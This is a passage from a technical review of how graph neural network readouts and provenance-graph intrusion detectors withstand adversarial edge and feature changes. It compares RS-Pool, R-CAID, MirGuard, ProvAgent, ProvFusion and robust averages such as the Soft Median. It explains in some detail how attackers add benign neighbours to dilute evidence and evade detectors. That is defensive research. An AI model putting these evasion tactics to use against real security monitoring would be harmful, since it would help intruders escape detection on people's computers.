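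The graph has $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, and the model has $L$ layers and final representations of dimension $d$. $B$ bounds the size of the representations, and $\deg(u)$ is the degree of node $u$. $\hat{w}_u$ is a sum over the walks of $L-1$ steps from $u$, with less weight on walks through well-connected nodes. For GIN, the square root is attached to the mean readout in the theorem but to the max readout in the proof. The table follows the proof.

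If all 20 nodes of a graph have the same degree, every $\hat{w}_u$ in a graph convolutional network is 1. With $d = 16$, the bounds are then $20\epsilon$ for the sum readout, $4\epsilon$ for the max and $\epsilon$ for the mean.

On graphs with a fixed size of 20 nodes, the sum is the mean multiplied by 20. The same perturbation therefore moves the sum 20 times as far as the mean, but this doesn't make the mean's labels 20 times as hard to flip. The differences between benign and malicious graphs are also 20 times as large under the sum, and the final classifier can adjust its threshold to match. A useful comparison should measure the movement relative to the distance from the decision boundary.

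Another weakness of the GIN bounds is that they stay above zero when $\epsilon = 0$, even though the output cannot change if the graph hasn't. They show how the guarantees worsen with the number of edges or the highest degree, but are of little use for small changes to the graph.

### How singular pooling works

The same paper proposes a new readout, robust singular pooling, or RS-Pool. It puts the final node representations into a matrix $H$ with one row per node, and finds the direction that the rows have most strongly in common. In mathematical terms, this is the dominant right singular vector,

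$$v_1 = \underset{\lVert v\rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\ \lVert Hv\rVert,$$

and the representation of the whole graph is $\tau v_1$, where $\tau$ sets its length.

The method computes $v_1$ without fully decomposing the matrix. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by $H^\top H$ and rescales it to length one. Two to five rounds are usually enough. On PROTEINS, training took 149 seconds, compared with 57 when the nodes were summed.

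The idea behind RS-Pool is that an attack with a limited budget distorts relatively few rows, while the dominant direction depends on all of them. How stable the direction is depends on the gap between the two largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which measure the strength of the two strongest directions. If $H'$ is the altered matrix, the angle $\theta$ between the old and new directions satisfies

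$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert H-H'\rVert}{\sigma_1-\sigma_2}.$$

A small change to $H$ can barely turn the vector unless the gap is small, in which case the two directions can easily swap places. Ennadir and colleagues use this to bound the effect of feature changes on a graph convolutional network, and they list the dependence on the gap as a limitation of the method.

They also note that the representation can never move further than $2\tau$, however large the attack. This bound does not prevent a label from flipping, because it holds for any two vectors of length $\tau$, including ones that point in opposite directions. Making $\tau$ smaller lowered the attack's success rate in their tests, but accuracy on unaltered graphs eventually fell too.

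RS-Pool could be a poor choice when the malicious nodes are a minority. Suppose that in the 20-node example every malicious node has the representation $(1, 0)$ and every benign node has $(0, 1)$. Then

$$H^\top H = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 15 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the dominant direction is $(0, 1)$, exactly as in a graph with no malicious nodes. The readout has treated the five malicious nodes as the distortion. If the numbers were reversed, with 15 malicious nodes and five benign ones, the direction would be $(1, 0)$ until the attacker added 11 benign nodes and then switch to $(0, 1)$. Real representations overlap more than these, so some of the minority's evidence would usually survive. But resistance to a few altered rows is different from resistance to many added ones.

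### Accuracy under attack

Ennadir and colleagues tested the readouts on eight datasets with attacks that could change up to 30% of each graph's edges. The strongest attack was usually a gradient attack like the one Dai and colleagues used. The table shows the accuracy of a two-layer graph convolutional network on six of the datasets before and after the gradient attack.

| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Max | RS-Pool |
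|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 74.2 → 45.8 | 70.8 → 34.2 | 73.2 → 28.2 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| D&D (proteins) | 75.1 → 6.7 | 70.1 → 12.6 | 74.1 → 8.7 | 74.6 → 30.4 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 70.6 → 23.4 | 67.9 → 14.1 | 68.2 → 19.7 | 70.1 → 26.3 |
| IMDB-B (social networks) | 52.9 → 52.0 | 62.7 → 61.3 | 56.7 → 32.0 | 62.0 → 61.7 |
| REDDIT-B (discussions) | 77.5 → 69.0 | 70.0 → 57.5 | 72.0 → 62.0 | 75.5 → 74.0 |
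| MSRC_9 (images) | 88.6 → 82.6 | 88.6 → 84.1 | 88.6 → 78.0 | 89.7 → 85.6 |

RS-Pool had the highest accuracy under this attack on all eight datasets, including when compared with four more elaborate pooling methods. The gains varied widely. On D&D it beat the next best method by 14 percentage points, but its accuracy was 30.4%, which is worse than guessing between the two labels.

The accuracy of the other readouts under attack does not follow the order of their bounds. The pooled representations did move in the order the bounds suggest, with the sum moving most, then the max, then the mean. But when edges were attacked on PROTEINS, the sum kept more accuracy than either of the others. The bounds cover changes to features rather than edges, but the mismatch also appears when features are attacked. When Ennadir and colleagues attacked features on D&D, the max kept 46.4% accuracy and both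 the sum and the mean kept 36.9%, although the mean has the lowest bound.

The max readout was also the most fragile in several tests with weaker attacks. One attack tried random edge changes and kept the most harmful. On D&D, it reduced accuracy to 19.7% with the max, 61.9% with the sum and 64.4% with the mean. In the 20-node example, by contrast, the max was safest because every change either added a low score or lowered an existing one, and neither can raise a maximum. A real edge change can create an extreme value at any position in a representation.

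With GIN in place of the graph convolutional network, RS-Pool again kept the most accuracy under the gradient attack, but it lost more accuracy on unaltered graphs. On PROTEINS, RS-Pool's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 43.1% under the attack, while max pooling's fell from 75.8% to 41.3%.

Changing the neighbourhood aggregation sometimes helped more than changing the readout. SoftMedian aggregation, which gives less weight to neighbours far from the median, raised accuracy under attack on D&D from 12.6% to 51.2% with a mean readout. Combining SoftMedian with RS-Pool gave 54.3%. The readout still mattered, because SoftMedian reached only 14.9% with a sum readout.

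Stronger attacks than the ones in these tests may be possible. Wan and colleagues had already found that a gradient attack could badly underestimate the vulnerability of a graph convolutional network on PROTEINS. Ennadir and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on RS-Pool that tries to shrink the gap between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, or one that adds nodes sharing a benign direction.

### Random noise is a weaker test

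In some studies, "robustness" means resistance to random errors. In *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared methods that shrink a graph in stages by dropping nodes or merging them into clusters. They randomly added edges, removed edges or hid node features, each with a probability of 50%. Methods that merge nodes were generally more robust than methods that drop them.

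We can infer little from those results about an attacker who chooses the changes. TopKPool, which drops nodes, was 72.0% accurate on PROTEINS with edges removed at random, slightly above its 70.8% on the original graphs. In the separate tests by Ennadir and colleagues, the gradient attack cut its accuracy on the same dataset from 73.2% to 48.5%. The two experiments used different models and amounts of change, but the contrast is the same as the one between ordinary and worst-case edges on Cora. The benchmark also covers only the staged methods, so it doesn't show how sum, mean and max readouts compare.

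### Counting the flagged nodes

A detector can also classify a whole graph by running a node-level classifier and counting the nodes it flags. If one flagged node is enough to flag the graph, adding benign nodes far from the malicious ones cannot prevent detection, so the attacker has to keep every malicious node from being flagged.

This can catch an attack even when the node-level classifier misses most of it. Suppose that a graph has 20 malicious nodes and each escapes with probability 0.9. If the escapes are independent, the probability of catching at least one is

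$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

Recall is only 10% at the node level but 88% at the graph level.

The drawback is false alarms, because every benign node is another chance to trigger the rule. The table is for a healthy graph of 1,000 nodes with a node-level false positive rate of 0.1% and, again, independent errors. Requiring more flagged nodes reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss an attack.

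| Flagged nodes required | Chance of catching enough of the 20 malicious nodes | Chance of a false alarm on a healthy graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 63% |
| 2 | 61% | 26% |
| 3 | 32% | 8% |

To keep the one-node rule's false alarms at 1% of healthy graphs, the node-level false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

The assumption that malicious nodes escape detection independently is often poor, because one classifier labels them all. A weakness that makes it miss one node may make it miss the rest, especially if the nodes behave alike or share neighbours. If all 20 escape together or not at all, the chance of catching any is 10%. In a less extreme case, a shared weakness hides every node half the time, and otherwise each escapes independently with probability 0.8. Each node still escapes 90% of the time overall, but the chance of catching at least one is only 49%.

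Dependence can also help the defender. Schuchardt and colleagues note that all predictions come from a single graph, so the attacker cannot make a different set of changes for each node. An edge that hides one node may have to be absent to hide another, and changes in distant parts of the graph count toward the same limit. On Citeseer, accounting for this raised the average number of feature changes they could prove harmless from 7 to 351. Multiplying separate escape probabilities can therefore make an attack look harder or easier than it is.

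The rule also has to use the number of malicious-looking nodes rather than their share of the graph. Suppose a detector flags a graph when at least 20% of its nodes look malicious. It would flag a 20-node graph with five such nodes, but adding six benign nodes lowers the share to 19%, and the attacker can again put them anywhere.

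## Host intrusion detectors that judge nodes and ones that judge whole graphs

A host intrusion detector looks for attacks on a computer by analysing the operating system's log of program activity. Many recent detectors turn this log into a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections. Each directed edge records an event, such as a process reading a file or starting another process. An attacker who controls a process can add edges between its node and benign ones by causing further events.

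Most of these detectors train only on benign activity and flag activity that differs from it, because examples of attacks are scarce and new attacks may not resemble them. Added benign neighbours help the attacker if they move the compromised node's representation closer to those of the benign training data.

### What each level decides

A whole-graph detector summarises a recorded session, or a period of activity on a machine, and compares the summary with those of benign graphs. A node-level detector scores each process, and sometimes each file and connection too. A common method sorts the benign training representations into clusters with centres $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ and scores a new node $v$ by its distance from the nearest centre:

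$$S(v) = \min_j \lVert h_v - c_j \rVert.$$

The detector flags the node if $S(v)$ is above a threshold.

Node-level detectors became common partly because attacks occupy so little of the graph. The standard test data come from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which professional attackers broke into monitored computers during ordinary use. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 malicious entities among about 281,600 in its test data for one of these datasets, CADETS-E3. Averaging all entities equally would give the malicious ones 0.02% of the weight.

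Node-level alerts are also more useful because they identify the responsible process. An analyst who learns only that a day's log is abnormal still has to find that process. Commercial security products already work at roughly the node level.

Evasion was another reason to move away from classifying whole graphs. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, evaded existing provenance detectors with a 100% success rate on public datasets, and later work describes those detectors as whole-graph classifiers.

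Detectors that judge nodes raise more false alarms than ones that judge whole graphs. On CADETS-E3, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 280 false alerts, or about four for every true one even if the detector found all 68 malicious entities. A compromised process's own neighbours can still dilute the evidence against it.

### Linking a process to its root causes

Neighbourhood aggregation covers only a few hops, but an attack may have entered the computer many events before it reached a particular process. In one DARPA exercise, the attacker compromised the Firefox browser through a hijacked website, then injected code into the process that handles remote logins. That process's immediate neighbours could look ordinary, and a network with two or three layers may miss its much stranger link to the browser.

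Goyal, Wang and Bates (2024), in *R-CAID*, therefore link each node directly to its root causes. They define these as files and network connections whose first recorded event sends information outwards. Their detector, R-CAID, makes a copy of each root and draws an edge from the copy to every node that the root could have influenced, at any distance. No edges lead into the copies, so their features never change. In simplified form, the update for node $v$ is

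$$h_v' = U\left(h_v,\ \left[A(N(v)) \,\Vert\, A(R(v))\right]\right),$$

where $N(v)$ contains the nodes with edges into $v$, $R(v)$ contains its copied roots, $A$ is an attention-weighted sum and $U$ is a small neural network. During training, the model learns to place processes that run the same program close together, without seeing the program's name among the features. It then uses distances from the benign clusters to find outliers.

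The defence relies on the fact that an attacker can add events but can't undo the ones that let them in. Suppose a malicious process has two parents with suspicion scores of 0.8, and its one root, an outside network address, also scores 0.8. Adding six benign parents with scores of 0.1 lowers the parents' average to 0.28, but the original root remains.

Adding benign parents can still dilute a node's root causes, because under R-CAID's definition the node also gains each parent's roots. If all six new parents share one benign root with a score of 0.1, a plain average over the roots falls from 0.8 to 0.45. Learned attention weights could make this effect smaller or larger. The R-CAID experiments did not measure it, because they relied on the assumption that the attack left the root causes unchanged.

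Goyal and colleagues compared R-CAID with a "vanilla GNN", their name for the same kind of network without root links. They assumed the attacker knew the model, training data and test data, and could add edges that a real operating system might never produce. They chose the edges using a supervised version of each model, because the clustering step has no training error for an attack to increase. R-CAID is the only one of the four defences in this section that its developers tested with an attack fitted to the model.

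The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random malicious process above a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | R-CAID, no attack | R-CAID, attacked | Vanilla GNN, no attack | Vanilla GNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theia | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.897 | 0.820 |
| Trace | 0.990 | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.541 |
| StreamSpot | 0.672 | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.469 |

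Theia and Trace are DARPA datasets, and StreamSpot contains recorded browsing sessions. The StreamSpot row is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 0.619 and 0.469 as the scores without an attack.

R-CAID still scored higher than the vanilla GNN under attack on all three datasets. On Trace, however, its score fell by 0.33 while the vanilla GNN's fell by 0.10, so R-CAID stayed ahead there only because it started much higher.

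The AUC also doesn't show how unevenly the attack worked. On Trace, R-CAID still caught 52% of the malicious processes with no false alarms. Given the overall AUC of 0.66, the other 48% must have ranked as more suspicious than only about 29% of benign processes on average. The attack seems to have hidden some processes very well and left others exposed. Detecting the exposed ones may be enough to catch an intrusion, since an analyst can trace the rest of it from one correct alert, but not to identify every process involved.

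On Theia, R-CAID could still catch every malicious process, but its false positive rate when doing so rose from 0.2% to 10%. That many false alarms could make the detector unusable on a busy computer.

These results don't give a firm lower limit on R-CAID's performance. Each added edge took one and a half to two hours to compute, so Goyal and colleagues restricted the number of edges, and they acknowledge that an attacker with more resources might do better. However, some of the edges in their tests may be impossible on a real computer.

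The root links also take a lot of memory to store, so R-CAID drops any root connected to more than a set share of the graph. In a test on another dataset, a limit of 5% reduced memory use by 97.6% and the AUC by only about 2.5%. An attacker might use this rule to get a malicious root dropped, but on Theia they would have to connect an average attack root to about 182,000 more entities, which would itself be conspicuous.

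### Training on altered but valid graphs

R-CAID adds information that is hard for an attacker to change. A detector can also learn to depend less on the details that are easy to change. Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, use contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same graph and different representations to unrelated graphs. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ represent two versions of one graph, the loss is

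$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(p_i,p_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(p_i,p_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum covers the graphs used for comparison, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Although this step compares whole graphs, MirGuard can then score individual nodes by their distance from benign clusters.

MirGuard makes the altered versions by adding or removing edges and nodes, and by swapping features between nodes of the same type. The new edges must make sense in a provenance graph. For example, a process can read a file or open a network connection, but a file can't connect directly to a network address. Unlike some forms of adversarial training, the method needs no malicious examples, which suits a detector that learns only from benign activity.

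Without an adversarial attack, MirGuard's F1 score for nodes was 0.99 on all three DARPA datasets. For whole graphs, it was 0.99 on StreamSpot and 0.96 on a harder dataset of simulated software supply-chain attacks.

Sang and colleagues then added edges between malicious and benign nodes and compared MirGuard with three earlier node-level detectors. The table gives the AUC at each alteration rate. The scores without an attack match those for CADETS, so the results seem to come from that dataset alone.

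| Detector | No attack | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 0.954 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.756 |
| MAGIC | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.745 |
| FLASH | 0.978 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| MirGuard | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.972 |

At the 50% rate, MirGuard's F1 score was 0.887, and the other detectors scored between 0.489 and 0.657. Some of those lower scores can't be right. The paper gives MAGIC a precision of 0.334 and an F1 score of 0.533, but at that precision F1 could not exceed 0.501 even if MAGIC caught every malicious node. ThreaTrace's figures have the same problem. MirGuard's AUC is still clearly higher than the others'.

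Giving malicious nodes the features of benign ones did less harm than adding edges. At the 50% rate, MAGIC's AUC fell only to 0.957.

MirGuard's test resembles its training, as with the hardened traffic detector. Training alters half of the elements in each graph, and the strongest test alters elements at the same rate. But a further experiment suggests that the benefit extends to kinds of change that training did not include. A version trained without edge alterations had an AUC of 0.971 against added edges, the same as the full version in that experiment.

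The contrastive step seems to matter more. Sang and colleagues replaced it with GraphSAGE and found that changing both edges and features at a 20% rate lowered the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.64. The same changes lowered the contrastive version's score only from 0.99 to 0.96. They set the amount of change in advance and did not tailor the changes to the detector, so neither result covers an attacker who searches for the edges that MirGuard handles worst.

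### Identity and agreement between views

Another way to limit the influence of benign neighbours is to check whether they are normal for the entity they are attached to. A web server and a file-copying tool are both processes, but they should behave differently. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) gives each entity an identity based on its process name, file name or network port. It then uses contrastive learning to pull together the representations of benign entities that share an identity and push apart those that don't.

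For each identity $c$, ProvAgent stores the average benign representation $\mu_c$ and a radius $R_c$ wide enough to contain at least 98% of the benign examples. It flags an entity that claims identity $c$ if

$$\lVert h_v - \mu_c \rVert > R_c \quad \text{or} \quad \arg\min_{c'} \lVert h_v - \mu_{c'} \rVert \ne c.$$

An entity raises an alert if it behaves too differently from others with the same identity, or more like something else. For example, a process called nginx, a web server, would raise an alert if it behaved like a file-search tool. This mismatch gives analysts an explanation as well as a score.

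This rule still produces many false alarms. On CADETS-E3, ProvAgent flagged 19 malicious entities and 1,941 benign ones. Some programs, such as one that moves files and one that waits, have different names but behave almost identically at this level. ProvAgent therefore passes its alerts to a group of language-model agents, which look for supporting evidence and related activity. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agents increased the number of attack indicators found on CADETS-E3 from 7 to 16 out of 22.

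Yang and colleagues take a different approach to false alarms in their detector, ProvFusion. They found that methods that score nodes often flag harmless novelties, such as a file with a new path, while methods that score edges can miss a compromised process performing common operations. ProvFusion scores each node in three ways:

- The attribute score measures how unusual its text is, such as a file path or command line.
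- The structural score measures how unusual its pattern of connections is, using only the types of nodes and events.
- The causal score is based on how poorly a model predicts the events in which the node takes part.

ProvFusion converts each score to a percentile of the benign validation data. Seven simple detectors then vote. Three use one score each, two combine the two highest scores, and two combine all three. Each detector's threshold is the highest score in the benign validation data. ProvFusion flags a node if at least four detectors flag it.

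Across six DARPA datasets, ProvFusion found an average of 24.8 malicious nodes per dataset, with 6.2 false alarms. Velox, the strongest competing detector by the researchers' main ranking measure, averaged 7.2 malicious nodes and 136.5 false alarms. With three more datasets included, ProvFusion found at least one malicious node in 16 of 17 attacks, but in several cases it missed most of them, including 44 of the 68 malicious nodes in CADETS-E3.

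### Replaying an earlier attack

Both 2026 studies tested robustness with the published code of the 2023 attack by Goyal and colleagues. Yan and colleagues applied it to CADETS-E3 and describe ProvAgent's performance as stable, with the results shown in a plot. They argue that added benign activity can make a compromised entity easier to detect, because the activity often doesn't fit the entity's identity. This argument is plausible for activity that is benign in general but unusual for that program, but it applies less to activity the program normally performs.

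Yang and colleagues give exact numbers for ProvFusion but don't name the dataset. The results fit the 68 malicious entities of CADETS-E3, so the first column of the table gives the unattacked result for that dataset. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines true and false positives and negatives into one score, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

| | No edges added | 1,000 edges | 3,000 edges | 5,000 edges |
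|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious nodes found | 24 | 24 | 23 | 22 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9 | 31 | 34 |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Yang and colleagues write that ProvFusion still identified every malicious entity it had originally found, but in their own figures this is true only with 1,000 added edges. It missed one of those entities with 3,000 added edges and two with 5,000. Missing two of 24 is still a small decline for an attack that added about 74 edges per malicious entity, if it spread them evenly.

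They also call the increase in false alarms slight. Thirty-four false alarms are a tiny share of 281,500 benign entities, but the proportion of alerts that were correct fell from 96% to 39%, which matters more to an analyst who has to investigate each alert.

How ProvFusion calculates its causal score may explain both effects. It takes the highest prediction error among a node's edges, so ordinary edges can't dilute one very suspicious event as they would a mean. This protection is incomplete because added edges also change the representations the model uses to predict each event. Taking the maximum also makes benign nodes vulnerable to false alarms, since one strange new edge can raise their score. On CADETS-E3, ProvFusion found as many malicious nodes with the causal score alone as with the full system, and it found none without that score.

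### Why the verdicts conflict

The studies seem to disagree about whether node-level detectors resist added edges. Yang and colleagues cite tests by Velox's developers in which the 2023 attack had little effect on node-level and edge-level detectors, including ThreaTrace, MAGIC and FLASH. In tests by Sang and colleagues, the same three detectors did much worse after edges were added.

The two kinds of test made different changes to the graph. As Yang and colleagues point out, the 2023 attack targets detectors that compare larger parts of a graph, and its changes may barely alter the evidence a node-level detector uses. Sang and colleagues instead connected malicious nodes to benign ones, which directly changes the neighbourhoods that node-level detectors aggregate. They may also have changed far more of the graph. The MirGuard tests used alteration rates of 10% to 50%, while adding 5,000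 edges to CADETS-E3 would increase its number of edges by about 0.1%.

A replayed or preset attack is also a weaker test than an adaptive one, because a detector that does well against it may do much worse against another alteration within the same budget. Even an adaptive attack can miss the worst alteration, particularly when the search is as slow as it was for R-CAID.

R-CAID's large loss on Trace is poor evidence that it is less robust than ProvFusion or ProvAgent, because its developers looked for its weaknesses in a way that the other studies did not. Yang and colleagues say that a more rigorous test would need adaptive attacks on detectors like theirs.

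### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A comparison of node-level and whole-graph detectors should use the same recorded activity and labels. Labels can differ widely between studies of the same dataset. Sang and colleagues count 12,846 malicious nodes in CADETS-E3, while Yang and colleagues count 68. In the first study, MAGIC has an F1 score of 0.97 without an attack. In the second, it finds 22 malicious nodes and raises about 16,500 false alarms, which gives an F1 score near zero. Differences in labels and test set-up can therefore outweigh any plausible difference between node-level and whole-graph detection. To use the same labels for both, researchers could call a graph malicious if it contains at least one malicious node.

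The budget should also be the same, in edges and in the kinds of event allowed. Ideally the attacks would also get equal computing time, since a detector may look strong on a large graph only because the attack had time for just a few edges. Each detector needs its own attack, fitted to it within the same limits, because one detector might handle a shared altered graph much better than the other.

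Attackers should have equal knowledge of both detectors, including which nodes are malicious. Sang and colleagues' set-up does not meet this condition. Their node-level tests target malicious nodes, but their whole-graph datasets don't identify those nodes, so the changes there affect randomly selected nodes or edges. A whole-graph detector could look more robust in such a test merely because the attack was less well targeted.

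Attackers differ in what they can do as well as in what they know. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) argue in *SoK* that robustness claims are meaningful only relative to the attacker's abilities, and they distinguish imitating normal behaviour from tampering with the log. In 28 of the 38 detector papers they audited, the researchers either trusted the recorded evidence or excluded its manipulation. R-CAID, ProvAgent and ProvFusion also assume that attackers can't alter the log, so their results cover added activity but not deleted or forged records.

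Node-level and whole-graph detectors need to be compared at the same false alarm rate, measured in a unit that means the same thing for both. A rate of 0.1% means one false alarm per thousand benign entities for a node-level detector, but one per thousand benign graphs for a whole-graph detector. A better unit would be false investigations per computer per week. Researchers could use benign data to set both detectors' thresholds so that they produce the same number of false investigations, keep those thresholds fixed during the attack, and report any new false alarms as well as missed attacks.

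Finally, both detectors should be judged on the same task. If the task is to discover that an intrusion took place, a node-level detector can miss most of the malicious nodes and still succeed, as long as its counting rule flags the graph. Yang and colleagues also measured how well ProvFusion ranked at least one node from each attack above benign nodes. With 5,000 added edges, its score on this measure was still perfect to two decimal places, though it flagged only 22 of the 68 malicious entities.

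## Replacing the mean with a robust average

One neighbour with an extreme value can shift a mean by any amount, and Chen and colleagues attributed the fragility of graph convolutional networks on Cora to this. They proposed aggregating neighbours with a median or a trimmed mean instead, and other researchers have since developed smoother versions that are easier to train. All of these averages resist a few extreme neighbours, but they fail when most neighbours are benign, and two or three added edges can create that majority around a node with few neighbours.

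### Four robust averages

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting, or the midpoint of the middle two if the list's length is even. A node's representation contains many numbers, so a model can take the median at each position separately. An attacker has to control about half of the values to move the median arbitrarily far, so the median's breakdown point is one half.

A trimmed mean drops the $g$ smallest and the $g$ largest values and averages the rest:

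$$\frac{1}{n-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{n-g} x_{(i)},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of $n$ values. It withstands $g$ extreme values but not $g+1$, so its breakdown point is $(g+1)/n$, or roughly the share trimmed from each end.

A median depends on only one or two of its inputs at a time, which gives a network little to learn from during training. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, started instead from the medoid, the member of a set with the smallest total distance to all the others. Their Soft Medoid is a weighted average that favours central values. Neighbour $i$ gets the weight

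$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_q\rVert\right)}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall with distance. The Soft Medoid becomes the medoid as $T$ approaches zero and the ordinary mean as $T$ grows very large.

A simple case shows why its breakdown point is one half. Suppose that $c$ original values all equal 0 and the attacker adds $a$ values that all equal $p$. An added value then has

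$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c-a)\,p}{T}\right)$$

times the weight of an original one. If the original values are in the majority, this ratio shrinks much faster than $p$ grows, so an extremely distant neighbour has almost no effect. If the added values are in the majority, the original ones lose their weight instead.

The Soft Medoid needs the distance between every pair of neighbours, so its cost grows with the square of the neighbourhood's size. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoided this with the Soft Median. It first finds the median $\bar{x}$ at each position and then weights each neighbour by its distance from that point:

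$$s_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_i\rVert / (T\sqrt{d})\right)}{\sum_q \exp\left(-\lVert \bar{x} - x_q\rVert / (T\sqrt{d})\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of positions.

| Average | Breakdown point for large $n$ | Cost for $n$ neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | $n$ |
| Median | 1/2 | $n \log n$ with sorting |
| Trimmed mean | Share trimmed from each end | $n \log n$ with sorting |
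| Soft Medoid | 1/2 | $n^2$ |
| Soft Median | 1/2 | About $n$ |

### Three benign neighbours are still enough

In this example, a compromised node's neighbourhood has suspicion scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the model flags the node if the average is above 0.5. The table shows how each average responds to one neighbour with a very extreme score and to ordinary benign neighbours that score 0.1. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and both soft averages use $T = 0.5$.

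| Average | Original | One neighbour at −100 | Two neighbours at 0.1 | Three neighbours at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | −24.40 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Soft Medoid | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Soft Median | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The extreme value barely changes the robust averages, but three ordinary benign neighbours are enough to flip the classification under all of them. With the median, as with the mean, the classification flips at three benign neighbours but not at two. The trimmed mean does slightly worse than the mean. It has already fallen to the threshold with two benign neighbours, because trimming removes the most suspicious score as well as one of the benign ones.

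In the office network, adding a single edge is enough to defeat the median. Laptop C's neighbourhood already contains one healthy machine, so adding another makes the number of benign scores equal to the number of malicious ones. The median falls from 0.6 to −0.1, a slightly larger drop than the mean's.

In larger neighbourhoods, the median can be much more robust or much less robust than the mean. The table gives the number of benign neighbours needed to bring the average of 30 equal scores below 0.5.

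| Original scores | Benign scores | Needed against the mean | Needed against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 23 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 151 | 31 |

The median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. This helps when the malicious scores are only just above the threshold, but hurts when the malicious evidence is strong and the added neighbours are only mildly benign, because 31 weak pieces of evidence then outweigh 30 strong ones.

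An attacker must add at least 30 edges to match a node's 30 existing neighbours, but only three to match three. Robust averages therefore protect poorly connected nodes least, and these are also the easiest nodes to flip under a mean. The attacker may need even fewer edges in a graph convolutional network, because the Soft Medoid's guarantee then depends on the neighbours' total weight instead of their number, and poorly connected neighbours have more weight. For example, two neighbours of degree 2 outweigh four of degree 16.

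The median also relies on most of the original neighbours being informative. That is reasonable on a citation network, where most neighbours share a paper's topic, but a compromised computer may have mostly healthy contacts before any attack. Suppose a compromised computer and one infected contact each score 0.8, and its eight healthy contacts each score 0.1. The mean of the ten scores is 0.24, which is still distinguishable from the 0.1 of a machine with only healthy contacts. The median is 0.1, because it discards the two high scores as outliers.

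### What the breakdown point leaves out

The Soft Medoid has a breakdown point of one half at every finite temperature, even when it is almost the same as the mean. With three original values, two added ones and a distance of 0.7 between the groups, an added neighbour has 25% of an original neighbour's weight at $T = 0.5$ and 99% at $T = 50$. At such high temperatures, the guarantee protects only against neighbours so distant that no real node could resemble them.

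Experiments support this calculation. In the 2020 paper, Geisler and colleagues measured how many added edges each model could provably withstand when it predicted by voting over many randomly altered graphs. On Cora-ML, a graph convolutional network with the Soft Medoid at $T = 50$ withstood 0.25 added edges on average, the same as an ordinary one, even though the Soft Medoid has the best possible breakdown point.

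Lower temperatures did help once the researchers also used graph diffusion, which gives poorly connected nodes more inputs by adding weighted links to nodes a few hops away. The table shows the results on Cora-ML.

| Aggregation | Added edges provably withstood, on average | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph convolutional network | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| The same with diffusion | 0.25 | 83.5% |
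| Median at each position, with diffusion | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| Medoid, with diffusion | 0.73 | 72.4% |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 1$, with diffusion | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Soft Medoid, $T = 0.2$, with diffusion | 0.89 | 77.0% |

Diffusion alone did not help, but together with the Soft Medoid it made poorly connected nodes up to eight times as robust by the researchers' overall measure. They attributed the weakness of these nodes to the fact that a robust average is less able to separate outliers from normal values when it has few inputs, and that a few added edges are enough to pass the breakdown point.

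Even the best model could provably withstand less than one added edge on average, and it was about five percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. A low temperature also discards unusual but genuine neighbours, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy. On Citeseer, accuracy fell less, from 71.0% to 70.2%.

The Soft Medoid was slow as well. One round of training on Cora-ML took 41 milliseconds, or 211 with diffusion, compared with 5 for the ordinary network. Models that better resisted added edges were more vulnerable to changes in the nodes' own features, at least in the main configuration.

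### The Soft Median on large graphs

Because the Soft Median takes less computation, Geisler and colleagues could test it on graphs with millions of nodes. They first attacked Cora-ML by altering 10% of its edges. The strongest attack on the Soft Median cut its accuracy from 82.4% to 75.2%, while the same attack cut an ordinary graph convolutional network's from 82.7% to 64.5%. The Soft Medoid did about as well, with accuracy falling from 81.9% to 76.1%.

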